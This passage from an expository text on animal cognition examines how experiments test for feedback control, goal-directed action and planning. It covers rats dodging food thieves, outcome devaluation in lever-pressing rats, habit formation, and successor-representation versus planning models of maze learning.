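If *G* is 50, the reference value *r* is 0 and the disturbance *d* is 10, then *x* is 10/51, or about 0.2. Without the loop, *x* would be 10, so the animal's action cancels 98% of the disturbance.

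If *d* doubles, *x* also doubles, to about 0.4. Because *x* is always 1/51 of *d*, the two correlate perfectly when there is no noise. An experimenter who expected a controlled variable to be uncorrelated with disturbances would wrongly conclude that this loop controls nothing. The size of the change in *x* is a better measure of control, since it is 1/51 of what it would be without control.

Measurement noise can hide the correlation between *d* and *x*. Suppose *d* varies with a standard deviation of 10, and measurements of *x* have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between *d* and the measured *x* then falls to about 0.1. Without the loop, the same errors would leave it at 0.98. So a correlation near zero may be a sign of control, but in a loop of this kind the correlation depends on how noisy the measurements are.

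Other controllers produce correlations near zero even without noise. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates one whose output keeps changing for as long as any error remains:

rate of change of output = *k*(*r* − *x*)

Here *k* sets how quickly the controller responds. Under a steady disturbance, the error eventually disappears. Under a slowly varying one, the remaining error depends on how fast the disturbance is changing, not on how large it is. Over a long run, a smoothly varying quantity that stays within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change. In a 1,000-second simulation, the disturbance's correlation with the controlled variable was 0.043, which Kennaway treats as indistinguishable from zero, and its correlation with the output was −0.999. The controlled variable varied about 1/23 as much as the disturbance.

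A small change in the variable doesn't prove control either. Kennaway compares controllers with a ball in a bowl, which moves in proportion to the force on it and rolls back when the force stops. A steep enough bowl could hold the ball's movement to the same 1/51 as the loop above. Unlike the bowl, a controller senses the variable and uses a source of energy to oppose the disturbance, so an experimenter has to complete the later steps of Powers's test to tell them apart.

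### Rats guarding their food

When one rat tries to steal another's food, the rat with the food swerves away. Heather Bell and Sergio Pellis proposed that the defender keeps a minimum distance between its nose and the robber's, turning as far as necessary. Earlier researchers thought the defender chose the angle of its swerve in advance, using information such as how long the food would take to eat and who the robber was. Bell and Pellis doubted this because robbers could learn to anticipate a fixed swerve, yet they rarely succeed in stealing.

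*Control in living systems* (Bell, 2013) reports Bell and Pellis's experiment in full. Seven hungry male rats defended food against a larger and a smaller cagemate in a clear cylinder 40 cm across, with a mirror underneath for filming. The food was either azuki beans or banana pellets, which are similar in size but take different times to eat. Bell and Pellis analysed 36 dodges from each of six rats and 34 from the seventh. They left out dodges against the wall because the wall would have limited the rat's movement.

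If the defender controls distance, the robber's movements should change how far the defender turns but have little effect on the distance between them. The robber's angle of movement correlated at 0.449 with the defender's angle and at −0.059 with distance. Distance also varied less than the defender's angle. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.308, compared with 0.413 for angle, and was lower in all seven rats.

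These results count against a fixed angle for each combination of food and opponent. The type of food affected how close the robber was when the defender began to dodge, but the final distance depended mainly on which rat was defending. Bell concludes that information about the food and opponent changes the reference value for distance instead of determining an angle.

The near-zero correlation is the weakest part of the argument, because poor measurement can also produce one. But the correlation of 0.449 shows that the tracking was accurate enough to detect a relationship. If the dodges are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval around −0.059 runs from about −0.18 to 0.07, which makes a strong linear relationship unlikely. The evidence from individual rats is less clear. In one rat, the robber's angle correlated almost as strongly with distance (−0.205) as with the defender's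 angle (0.219).

Bell and Pellis also relied on correlations without calculating how much the distance would have changed if the defender had stayed still. Their results therefore don't show what share of the disturbance the rats cancelled. They could have estimated this from the videos by assuming the defender stayed at its starting position while the robber followed its actual path.

The robber's angle also explains only a modest share of the variance in the defender's, about 20% given the correlation of 0.449. Bell contrasts models based on control, which can account for as much as 99% of the variance in behaviour, with stimulus-response models, which typically account for less than 40%. By that standard, the rat result looks more typical of a stimulus-response model. The 99% figure comes from human tracking tasks like Powers's, where a correlation of 0.995 corresponds to 99% of the variance.

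It would be unfair to expect a correlation of 0.995 from rats. In the tracking task, a practised person moves one handle along one line, and the experimenter knows the disturbance exactly, whereas the robber's angle captures only part of what the defending rat has to deal with. The human correlation shows that the person did the task well, but not what mechanism they used. The cursor's position is the sum of the disturbance and the handle's effect, so anyone who holds the cursor still must move the handle to cancel the disturbance.

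### Crickets and a simulated rat

Bell, Pellis and their colleagues repeated the study with female field crickets. Some biologists had thought that insects' fast defensive movements were ballistic, meaning the animal cannot adjust them after they begin. Each defender went six days without food, then received a 3 mm piece of cat food and faced an equally hungry robber.

Crickets hold food in their jaws, which leaves all six legs free for escape. The cricket with the food pivoted away in all 67 cases when a robber came from the front, and ran straight ahead in 172 of 175 cases when the robber came from behind. The crickets are about 2 cm long, and their escape paths ranged from less than 1 cm to more than 30 cm, so the escape was not a movement of fixed length.

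Bell also wrote a computer simulation in which the defending rat had one rule for dealing with the robber. If the robber was too close, the defender moved in a partly random direction until the robber was far enough away. The simulated robber tracked the food, made five attempts to steal it, then moved away. The program contained no instruction to pivot or run, but the simulated defender pivoted away from robbers in front of it and moved straight ahead when they came from behind.

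The table compares the simulation with the animals, using path length as the measure of movement. Bell reanalysed the earlier videos of the rats to measure their path lengths.

| Measure | Rats | Pivoting crickets | Running crickets | Simulated rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of escapes | 246 | 56 | 84 | 20 |
| Correlation of robber's path with defender's path | 0.512 | 0.548 | 0.732 | 0.808 |
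| Correlation of robber's path with distance | −0.083 | 0.008 | −0.045 | 0.288 |
| Coefficient of variation, defender's path | 0.463 | 0.452 | 0.465 | 0.471 |
| Coefficient of variation, distance | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.193 | 0.267 |

Distance was the steadier measure in every group. Bell reports a correlation of 0.18 between the robber's path and distance for all the cricket escapes together, with a *p*-value of 0.762. This must be a misprint, because a correlation of 0.18 in 281 escapes would have a *p*-value well below 0.01. A correlation of 0.018 would fit the reported *p*-value.

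The simulation is the only case in the table where we know the defender regulates distance, yet its correlation between the robber's path and distance is the furthest from zero. Bell attributes this partly to a different way of measuring distance and partly to imprecise handling of collisions. With only 20 escapes, which Bell selected from 247 recordings as suitable for analysis, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.65. The simulation shows that one simple rule can produce this kind of dodging, but it gives little support for using a null correlation to detect that rule.

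Distance also correlated with the length of the defender's own path, at 0.540 in the rats, 0.701 in pivoting crickets and 0.488 in running ones. If the defenders had moved only to cancel the robber's approach, longer escapes would not have left them further away. Bell's explanation is that a defender must first reach its preferred distance and then maintain it. This is plausible, since distance increased during the escape and kept increasing after the robber stopped. But a defender that simply ran a variable distance would show the same correlation.

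A more serious problem is that the robber follows the food, so it is not an independent disturbance. Suppose each defender chose the length of its escape at random before setting off, and the robber gave up the chase at roughly the same distance from it every time. The two paths would be correlated, the final distance would vary little, and the robber's path need not be correlated with that distance. Yet only the robber would be using feedback, because the defender's movement would be fixed in advance.

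An experimenter could rule this out with a mechanical robber that follows a preset path and sometimes speeds up or turns after the defender has begun to move. The defender would adjust its escape to these changes if it were using feedback, but not if it were carrying out a movement chosen at the start.

### Removing whiskers and sight

Bell then used videos of earlier experiments to look at what happened when rats lost some of the senses they might use to judge distance. In one group, the experimenters had shaved off the rats' whiskers. In another, they had also removed the rats' eyes shortly after birth.

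| Group | Dodges | Robber's path with defender's path | Coefficient of variation, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60 | 0.802 | 0.253 |
| No whiskers | 62 | 0.824 | 0.302 |
| No whiskers or sight | 24 | 0.767 | 0.201 |

The correlation between the robber's path and distance was not significant in any group. The rats without whiskers or sight began to dodge when the robber was closer and kept a smaller distance, but otherwise showed the same pattern as the others.

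Bell takes this as evidence that the control system is robust. Under Powers's test, however, the last step is incomplete, because blocking the right sense should end control, and here control continued. The rats may have used hearing, smell or touch on other parts of the body, just as the statue in Powers's example relied on strain gauges rather than the photocell. Until someone finds a sense whose loss ends control, the test has not identified what the rats are sensing, and it may not be the distance between noses.

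The results for the blinded rats are uncertain for other reasons. The correlation between the robber's path and distance was −0.097 across 24 dodges, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.32. Some videos were missing labels, so Bell worked out which rats were blind partly by comparing the distance at which they began to dodge with published values. The finding that blind rats began to dodge at a shorter distance is therefore circular.

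Rats raised without playmates had intact senses but kept a larger distance than normally raised rats. Bell suggests that isolation changed their reference value. The larger distance fits the theory, but so would many other differences, because the theory does not predict how upbringing should change a reference value.

### Honey bees in the wind

Unlike the robber, a fan blows the same way whatever the animal does. Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, trained 14 honey bees to land on an orange disc for sugar water, then turned on a fan 20 cm away. They moved the fan after every three trials, so that the wind came from three directions. Thirteen of the bees landed in all nine of their trials with wind. In 111 of the 114 successful landings that the researchers could analyse on video, the bee made its last approach into the wind, wherever the fan stood.

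The bees varied their routes and still reached the food. Jones and colleagues interpret this as control of the distance to the food, with a reference value of zero. But they didn't estimate where the wind would have carried a bee that made no correction, or block any of the bees' senses. They also cite evidence that landing bees slow down by holding constant the rate at which the target's image expands. A bee that controlled this rate would also reach the food, without sensing distance.

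### What a positive result can separate

Powers's test can distinguish feedback from a response fixed in advance if the disturbance is independent and unpredictable. If the disturbance were regular, an animal could learn it and prepare the right movement. The animal studies suggest that feedback is more likely than a fixed response, but none of them completes the test.

Disturbing a variable in both directions can also show whether feedback corrects deviations both ways or only one way. A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling will correct a room that is too hot or too cold. The simulated rat corrects only distances that are too short, and does nothing to keep a retreating robber nearby. Bell and Pellis studied attempts at theft, so their results support a minimum-distance rule but don't show that rats try to hold the distance at one value.

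Even a complete test with a positive result would not show that the animal represents a goal. Suppose one rat moves away from a nearby robber because it wants to keep its food and knows the robber might take it, while another follows the rule "if the robber is closer than *d*, move away". Both would keep about the same distance, cancel the same disturbances and fail when they could no longer sense the robber.

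Bell's simulated rat follows the second rat's rule, and the program gives it no way to predict what its movements will achieve. *Evolving the tactics of play fighting* (Bell, Bell and colleagues, 2015) reports a later simulation of a keep-away game in which agents again reproduced the usual defensive tactics without stored behavioural programs or predictions. These simulations show that dodging doesn't require a represented goal, but they cannot show that real rats lack one.

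Some supporters of perceptual control theory would reject the distinction between the two rats. Bell writes that under the theory all behaviour is goal-directed, with no true division between that and automatic behaviour. This follows if a goal is just a reference value, since *d* is a reference value for both rats. But that definition leaves open whether either rat's dodging depends on knowing that it saves the food and on still wanting that food, which an experimenter cannot find out by changing only the distance.

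## Changing what an outcome is worth or whether the action produces it

An experimenter can test whether a rat acts to get food by making the rat want the food less, or by changing whether the action still produces it. An action that depends on a goal should decline in both cases. Most such experiments use rats pressing levers, because the experimenter can control exactly what a press produces and when.

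### Belief and desire

The two criteria for goal-directed action in the strict sense come from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues. In 1990, Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes treated an animal's knowledge of what its action produces as a belief, and the value it places on that outcome as a desire. They argued that researchers should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both.

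*GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, argues that the criteria include unnecessary theoretical assumptions. Their wording can mislead, since a rat's "belief" here need only be a stored link from pressing to sucrose that affects whether it presses. But using different terms would not change the experiments.

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended their criteria with the case of a pigeon. The bird had learned that food followed a small visual signal, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which it pecked. The pecking died out, so the food came back, and the pecking started again. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

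Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might go on believing that its approach works, because it still gets food some of the time. But the pigeon got food only when it did not peck, and getting that food started it pecking again. This cycle follows from the rule "peck at whatever signals food", but not from a belief that pecking brings food. Someone who saw only the early trials would have concluded that the bird pecked to get food.

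### Devaluing an outcome away from the lever

Outcome devaluation has three stages. First, a rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride to make it feel sick. After a few such meals, the rat refuses the pellets. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts the presses without delivering any pellets.

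A rat with only Thorndike's link should press as much as before, because the link contains no information about pellets that illness could change, but a rat that knows pressing brings pellets should press less once it no longer wants them.

The test is run in extinction, meaning that pressing the lever delivers no pellets. If it did deliver them, the rat would press, taste something nasty, and press less the next time, which is how Thorndike's theory says an animal learns. Without pellets, the rat can't learn a new rule for the lever this way. It can press less than a comparison group that still likes the pellets only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. Both groups may also learn during the test that the lever no longer produces pellets, so that learning would not explain the difference between them.

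| What the experimenter does | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Removes the lever while the rat eats and falls ill | The illness punished the act of pressing |
| Gives a comparison group the same pellets and injections on separate days | The injections left the rat weak, frightened or less hungry in general |
| Delivers no pellets during the test | The rat learned from bad pellets not to press |
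| Offers the pellets again afterwards | The rat kept pressing because it still liked the pellets |

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the first clear result of this kind. Their hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food pellet and received another type regardless of what they did. One group was then made ill after eating the pellets it had pressed for, and the other after eating the free ones. In the extinction test, the rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food they used to eat in the box, so neither illness nor a less attractive box explains the difference.

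### Three replies from rules

A rule-based model can include hunger in its conditions, with a rule such as "if hungry and at the lever, press". Some experimenters devalue a food by letting the rat eat its fill. This rule predicts that the rat will then press less, even though the rule contains no information about what pressing produces. But it predicts the same decline on every lever, so experimenters can test it by training each rat on two actions with different outcomes and devaluing only one outcome.

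Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues used this design in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), with one lever for food pellets and another for vanilla-flavoured sucrose solution. After 15 days of training, the rats went through five two-day cycles with the levers withdrawn. On one day of each cycle they consumed one outcome and received lithium chloride, and on the other day they consumed the other outcome and received harmless salt water. Half the rats developed an aversion to the pellets and half to the sucrose. In the group whose presses had been rewarded about once every 90 seconds, the rats then pressed less on the lever for the outcome they had become averse to, although their general hunger was the same at both levers.

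The defender could split hunger into an appetite for pellets and an appetite for sucrose, and link each one to its own lever. But Thorndike's mechanism seems unlikely to produce those links. During training the rats had both appetites whenever they pressed either lever, so reward should have linked both appetites to both levers.

Pavlovian approach offers a better rule-based explanation. Animals are drawn to things that signal food, as the pigeon was, and a rat that has gone off a food might be less excited by the box where it used to eat it. That wouldn't explain a difference between two levers in the same box, but each lever may become a signal for its own outcome, and the rat may simply spend less time near the one that signals the food it now dislikes. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues addressed this possibility by giving rats a single pole to push left for one food and right for another.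 Devaluing one food reduced pushes in the direction that had earned it, although both pushes started with the pole in the same place.

Hull's theory contains a subtler reply, which doesn't require the rat to represent the pellets. Hull proposed that a rat in a place where it has often eaten starts to make small parts of the eating response, such as chewing, before any food arrives. The feeling of chewing is a stimulus that can become linked to pressing. If illness puts the rat off the pellets, it no longer chews in anticipation, so the stimulus disappears and the pressing declines.

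With two outcomes, this theory needs a different anticipatory response for each. That is plausible for pellets, which a rat chews, and sucrose solution, which it licks. But thirsty rats also distinguish between actions that earn drinks differing only in an added flavour, and respond less for the flavour that has since made them ill. A follower of Hull could suppose that each flavour produces its own tiny, invisible response. This would preserve the theory by broadening the meaning of "response", as Suppes's implicit responses do. However, an internal event that is specific to one outcome, occurs before the outcome arrives and changes with its value functions as an expectation.

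### What rats learn by tasting

Bernard Balleine showed in 1992 that making a rat hungry may not make it press more at once, as it would if hunger were simply a condition in the rat's rule. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes the study. Rats learned to press for an unfamiliar food while they were full. When Balleine made them hungry and tested them in extinction, they pressed no faster. Rats that had also eaten the food while hungry did press faster.

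The effect also works in the other direction. Rats that learned to press for pellets while hungry kept pressing after eating as much ordinary food as they wanted, unless they had previously eaten the pellets on a full stomach. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat has to learn how much a food or drink is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state. They called this incentive learning.

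Lopez and Paredes-Olay tested the idea with thirst. Before training, their rats alternated between days with free water and days without it. Half tasted a sweet solution on days without water, and half on days with it. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while they had free water. After a further reminder of its taste, they took an extinction test, half of them thirsty and half not, which made four groups of seven. The rats that were thirsty in the test and had tasted the solution when thirsty before training pressed more than the other three groups. Thirsty rats without that experience pressed no more than rats that were not thirsty.

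When the solution was available again, both thirsty groups pressed at similarly high rates. The inexperienced rats evidently found the solution just as rewarding once they got it, but before that they had pressed as if they didn't know it would be rewarding.

In another experiment, Lopez and Paredes-Olay trained 16 rats on two levers, one for sucrose solution and one for maltodextrin solution. Each rat had tasted one of these when thirsty and the other when not. When the rats were thirsty and chose between the levers in extinction, they favoured the lever for the solution they had tasted when thirsty. The rats were equally thirsty whichever lever they pressed, so a rule based only on thirst cannot explain the preference.

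Balleine and Dickinson found that making rats ill once after they drank sucrose did not reduce their lever pressing until they tasted sucrose again. Robert Rescorla then reported a decline after a single illness without any second taste. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) attributes the conflict to how close each action was to the reward. In the earlier experiments, the rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the sucrose, and their panel pushing declined straight away. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last step before the reward.

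Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, with the order reversed for half of them. After one session with sucrose as the reward, the rats received lithium chloride to make them ill. Eight received it immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no reward available, the immediate group performed the second action less often than the delayed group, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Those rats performed the first action less often than the rest, but the second action just as often.

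Balleine and colleagues concluded that Pavlovian signals directly influence the last action before the food, while earlier actions depend on the food's value as the rat has experienced it. The Pavlovian reply is therefore correct for some behaviour. If an experimenter measures only the last action, a devaluation effect may not be evidence of desire in the strict sense, so an earlier action is a better test.

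Incentive learning also constrains what a successful rule model must contain. A model fits the results if it stores two facts, "the left lever brings sucrose" and "sucrose is very good when I'm thirsty", and has a rule that selects the action whose stored outcome has the highest stored value. This model consists of rules with internal state, but its stored facts are a belief and a desire in Heyes and Dickinson's sense. The experiments rule out explanations that rely only on links from situations to responses, even if those links also depend on thirst or hunger. They don't show that the rat can plan a route or foresee a chain of events, because a model needs only one stored outcome for each action to reproduce the results.

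### Making the action irrelevant

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as attractive as before and makes the action useless for getting it. Researchers measure how much difference an action makes by subtracting one probability from another:

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome given action) − *P*(outcome given no action)

Suppose a rat presses a lever in 1,200 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour. Each second with a press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet, and the other seconds produce none. The rat earns about 60 pellets, and Δ*P* is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The experimenter then adds a 5% chance of a pellet in each second without a press. If the rat presses as often as before, it now gets about 180 pellets an hour, 60 of them straight after a press. But Δ*P* is now 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and the rat would get about 180 pellets even if it never pressed the lever.

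Pellets still follow presses as often as before, so a theory based only on these pairings predicts no decline in pressing. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, varied the contingency between rats' lever presses and rewards from positive through zero to negative. The rate of pressing depended on the contingency and not just on how closely rewards followed presses. The pigeon's schedule is an extreme negative case. Food never came when the pigeon pecked and always came when it didn't, so Δ*P* was −1, but the pecking kept returning.

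Hammond's result does not by itself show that rats know what pressing does, because free rewards also draw a rat away from the lever to the place where they arrive, reduce its appetite, and reward whatever else it is doing. Using two different outcomes helps here too. If one lever earns pellets, the other earns sucrose, and the free rewards are all sucrose, trips to the food tray should interfere with both levers equally. Dickinson and C. W. Mulatero reported in 1989 that rats in this kind of experiment cut back more on the action whose outcome they were getting free.

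A rat given a lot of free sucrose may also tire of sucrose specifically, and so press the sucrose lever less even if it has learned nothing about the contingency. An experimenter can check this by testing the rats without rewards on a later day, when their appetite for sucrose has recovered. Because devaluation changes the value of the outcome and degradation changes what the action does, the two work best together.

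### When training makes a rat insensitive

Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation no longer reduced pressing after long training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Psychologists came to treat this as the defining sign of habit, a response that the situation triggers whatever its outcome is now worth. On this view, rats start with goal-directed actions, and practice turns them into the links between situation and response that Thorndike described.

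The amount of practice poorly predicts whether an action will become a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. Devaluing the pellets still reduced their pressing, whether they had trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions. The longest training included about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas rats that can press for a whole session without such signals may form a habit after about 360.

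In these experiments, about half the tones had ended without a reward. When Bouton's group rewarded rats at least once in every tone, the rats did become insensitive to devaluation. Rats rewarded in only half the tones remained sensitive, although they had the same total number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing when the reward is predictable, and that behaviour becomes habitual when attention lapses. But when the signal was the insertion of the lever itself, rats formed habits even with unpredictable rewards. Bouton also reports that surprising rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again, so training had not erased the rat's knowledge of what pressing produced.

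Hu and colleagues found that the frequency of reward matters too. One group of rats could earn a reward about every 15 seconds, and after about 1,400 rewards, devaluing the reward did not reduce their lever pressing. Devaluation did reduce pressing in the group on a 90-second schedule, but that group had received only about 470 rewards. In the next experiment, they swapped the totals by changing how long each lever was available, and devaluation then reduced pressing in both groups. In these experiments, the effect was absent only when rats had received about 1,400 rewards on the faster schedule.

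### Why the absence of an effect proves little

A devaluation effect is evidence that an animal uses what it knows about an outcome, but the absence of an effect does not establish the opposite. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that an animal may press equally for the devalued and the still-valued outcome because it is confused, never learned which action produced which outcome, or is exploring after noticing that rewards have stopped. Heyes and Dickinson add that an experimenter who overlooked incentive learning could make hungry rats thirsty, see no change in how they worked for sucrose solution, and wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal.

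Small samples add to the problem. If devaluation really reduces pressing by 25%, and individual rats' pressing rates vary with a standard deviation of 40% of the average, an experiment with eight rats in each group would miss the effect about four times in five. To show that longer training changed the effect of devaluation, the researcher therefore has to test whether the effects after short and long training differ from each other. A significant effect after short training and none after long training isn't enough.

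A researcher who analyses a longer stretch of the test is also more likely to find no difference, because pressing for both outcomes falls towards zero when no rewards arrive, and the gap between them usually shrinks. Averages can also hide habits. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Eva Pool and colleagues in which the average across all the human participants showed a significant devaluation effect, even though about two thirds of them responded roughly equally for devalued and valued food. The other third responded much less for the devalued food.

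It has proved especially hard to train habits in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that extensively trained volunteers kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it, while volunteers with less training cut back. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Two were replications of Tricomi's experiment, two used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and one measured slips of action in a task with rewards.

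These failures show that devaluation tests cannot yet reliably detect habits in people, even after training that ought to create them. People could still have habits, since a laboratory task lasting a few days is a weak imitation of years of driving to work. Participants may also notice that the test differs from training and start to think about what they are doing.

### Habits inside a plan

Even real insensitivity to devaluation may come from learned action sequences rather than a link between a stimulus and a response. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) propose in *Habits as action sequences* that practice joins actions into sequences that the animal then chooses as single units. Suppose a rat has pressed the lever and gone to the food tray so often that the two movements have become one unit. It still chooses the unit for the outcome it expects, but it no longer works out what each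 step leads to. If the pellets lose their value while the rat is away from the lever, the unit's stored value stays the same and the rat keeps pressing.

Action sequences also explain errors that a simple preference for highly rewarded actions does not. A monkey that has learned to press a series of buttons for a reward will finish the series even if the reward arrives halfway through. Dezfouli and colleagues quote a person who meant to take off only their shoes but took off their socks as well.

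They also report that rodents whose pressing had been insensitive to devaluation became sensitive again during a long extinction test. They think the missing rewards broke the sequence into separate actions that the animal could evaluate individually. If pressing depended only on a stimulus-response link, extinction should weaken it but not make it sensitive to the outcome's value. Bouton's account can also explain the recovery, because the unexpected absence of reward might draw the animal's attention back to what it is doing. The finding is therefore evidence against simple stimulus-response links, but it doesn't show which of these accounts is right.

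If the sequence account is correct, a habit can be part of a goal-directed system. For example, a driver who sets off for the dry cleaner's and ends up at work chose to drive for a reason, then followed a familiar series of turns out of habit. A modeller who used a condition-action rule for every action that is insensitive to changes in its outcome's value, or in whether it produces that outcome, would miss the choice that started the sequence.

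### Looking for habits directly

Researchers have begun to look for effects that habits should produce, instead of inferring habits from the absence of an effect. In *Action Slips* (2025), Wood and Mitchell reported two such experiments. Volunteers learned to move a joystick one way when the screen turned green, to earn points towards jellybeans, and the other way when it turned blue, to earn points towards Pringles. In the standard test, a picture showed which snack was available, and then the screen turned green or blue. The volunteers had to ignore the colour and make the movement that earned the pictured snack. If the colour triggers the movement they learned to make to it, people should make more errors when the picture requires the other movement.

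They did make more errors, but the amount of practice seemed to matter little. Wood and Mitchell trained one group of 66 people for 240 trials and another group of 66 for only 24. The conflicting colour reduced accuracy in both groups, and the data were about five times more likely if the amount of training made no difference to the effect than if it did. Most psychologists would not call a response that interferes after 24 trials a habit. The colour might also bring its snack to mind, and the thought of the snack might prompt the movement, in which case the response would still involve an outcome.

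In the other experiment, the test displayed both snacks with a cross over the one now worth nothing, and a leaderboard encouraged people to compete for points. The 62 people analysed made few errors, and conflicting colours had no significant effect. The evidence for no effect was weak, because the data were only about twice as likely if the colours made no difference as if they did. Both experiments excluded anyone who scored below 80% in the test, 21 of 83 people in this one and 39 of 171 in the comparison of training lengths. Wood and Mitchell did this to remove people who had misunderstood the instructions, but it may also have removed those most prone to slips.

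Animal studies have produced better evidence. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karly Turner and Balleine in which signals indicated to rats which of two levers would produce a reward. The rats' choices became insensitive to devaluation, but the rats still chose the lever that each signal indicated, which they would not have done if they had been confused or uninterested.

Comparing the same animal in two settings is an even stronger test. Watson and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Christina Gremel and Rui Costa trained mice to press the same lever for the same food in two contexts, with different reward schedules. Devaluing the food reduced the mice's pressing in one context but had little effect in the other. The reduction showed that the mice knew what the lever produced and that the devaluation had worked, which rules out two of the most common explanations for a missing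 effect. Damage to the striatum, a region deep in the brain, can also shift rodents from either pattern to the other, depending on which part is damaged.

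## Testing for planning with new routes and future needs

A rat that stops working for a devalued food needs only one stored outcome for each action. Planning requires the animal to combine several facts, such as that a turn leads to a corridor and the corridor leads to food. To test for planning, an experimenter lets the animal learn these facts on separate occasions, then offers a choice in which the combined facts favour one action and past reward favours either a different action or none. The first choice matters most, because the animal can learn from its result before choosing again.

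### Learning a maze that contains no food

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze, one trial a day. One group found food at the end every day, and another never found any. The third found food for the first time on day 11. On day 12 it did as well as the group that had always found food, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data. Tolman called this latent learning.

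On Thorndike's theory, the third group should have learned nothing about which turns to take during the ten days without a food reward. The single rewarded run on day 11 can't easily explain the improvement either, because a reward at the end of the run would also have strengthened any wrong turns the rat made during it.

In the early runs, the experimenter took the rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which may have acted as a reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes a later study by Karn and Munn that bears on this. One group of rats explored an empty maze until they reached the place where food would later be. Another group explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. The first group later learned the route to food fastest, so ending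 at the right place helped. But the second group still learned faster than rats that had never explored, including rats that the experimenters had only accustomed to confinement.

The rats had therefore learned something about the maze itself. That could have been a full model of which place leads to which, or something simpler.

### Three learners and two corridors

Suppose a rat starts at a junction. Turning left leads through corridor 1 to box A, which holds 10 pellets. Turning right leads through corridor 2 to box B, which holds 2. After many runs, a model-free learner has stored a value of 10 for turning left and 2 for turning right, but not where the pellets were.

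A second kind of learner uses the successor representation, which stores how often the learner can expect to visit each place after a given choice. It stores the reward at each place separately, and multiplies the two when it has to choose:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′)

Here *M* is the expected number of visits to place *s*′ after taking action *a* in place *s*, *R* is the reward at *s*′, and the sum runs over all places. Most versions give later visits less weight, but that makes no difference here. Turning left leads to one visit to box A and none to box B, so its value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 10. The value of turning right is 0 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 2.

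A planner stores only single steps, such as "left leads to corridor 1" and "corridor 1 leads to box A", and joins them in sequence when it makes a choice.

All three learners go left. The experimenter then empties box A and puts the rat directly into it, so the rat finds it empty without making the turn. In a separate test, with both boxes full again, the experimenter switches the far ends of the corridors, so that corridor 1 leads to box B and corridor 2 to box A. The rat learns this by starting inside each corridor, never at the junction. The table shows what each learner computes when it next stands at the junction.

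| Learner | After training | Box A emptied | Corridors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Left 10, right 2: goes left | Left 10, right 2: goes left | Left 10, right 2: goes left |
| Successor representation | Left 10, right 2: goes left | Left 0, right 2: goes right | Left 10, right 2: goes left |
| Planner | Left 10, right 2: goes left | Left 0, right 2: goes right | Left 2, right 10: goes right |

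Only the swap test distinguishes the successor learner from a planner. The learner passes the empty-box test because it stores rewards separately from visits. It fails after the swap because it still predicts that turning left leads to box A, and it updates that prediction only when it turns left.

The result also depends on what the learner stores predictions for. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated learners that check the value of each neighbouring place before moving. In this small maze, such a learner would find the updated prediction for corridor 1 and correctly go right. To test for planning, the experimenter would need longer corridors, with the change several steps from the junction.

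Russek and colleagues also describe successor learners that recompute their predictions when they choose, or update them between trips by replaying remembered steps, as Sutton's Dyna updated its values. These learners can pass the second test. A rat that passes has joined the two facts, but it may have done so while resting in its cage rather than at the junction.

Researchers have run both tests on people, using sequences of pictures in place of corridors. In one version, described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learned two sequences of three stimuli that ended in different rewards. They then saw only the later parts, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and chose between the two starting points. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found in two experiments of this general kind that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed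 sequences (*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*). A planner that had learned both changes equally well should have handled both, so people seem to rely at least partly on stored predictions.

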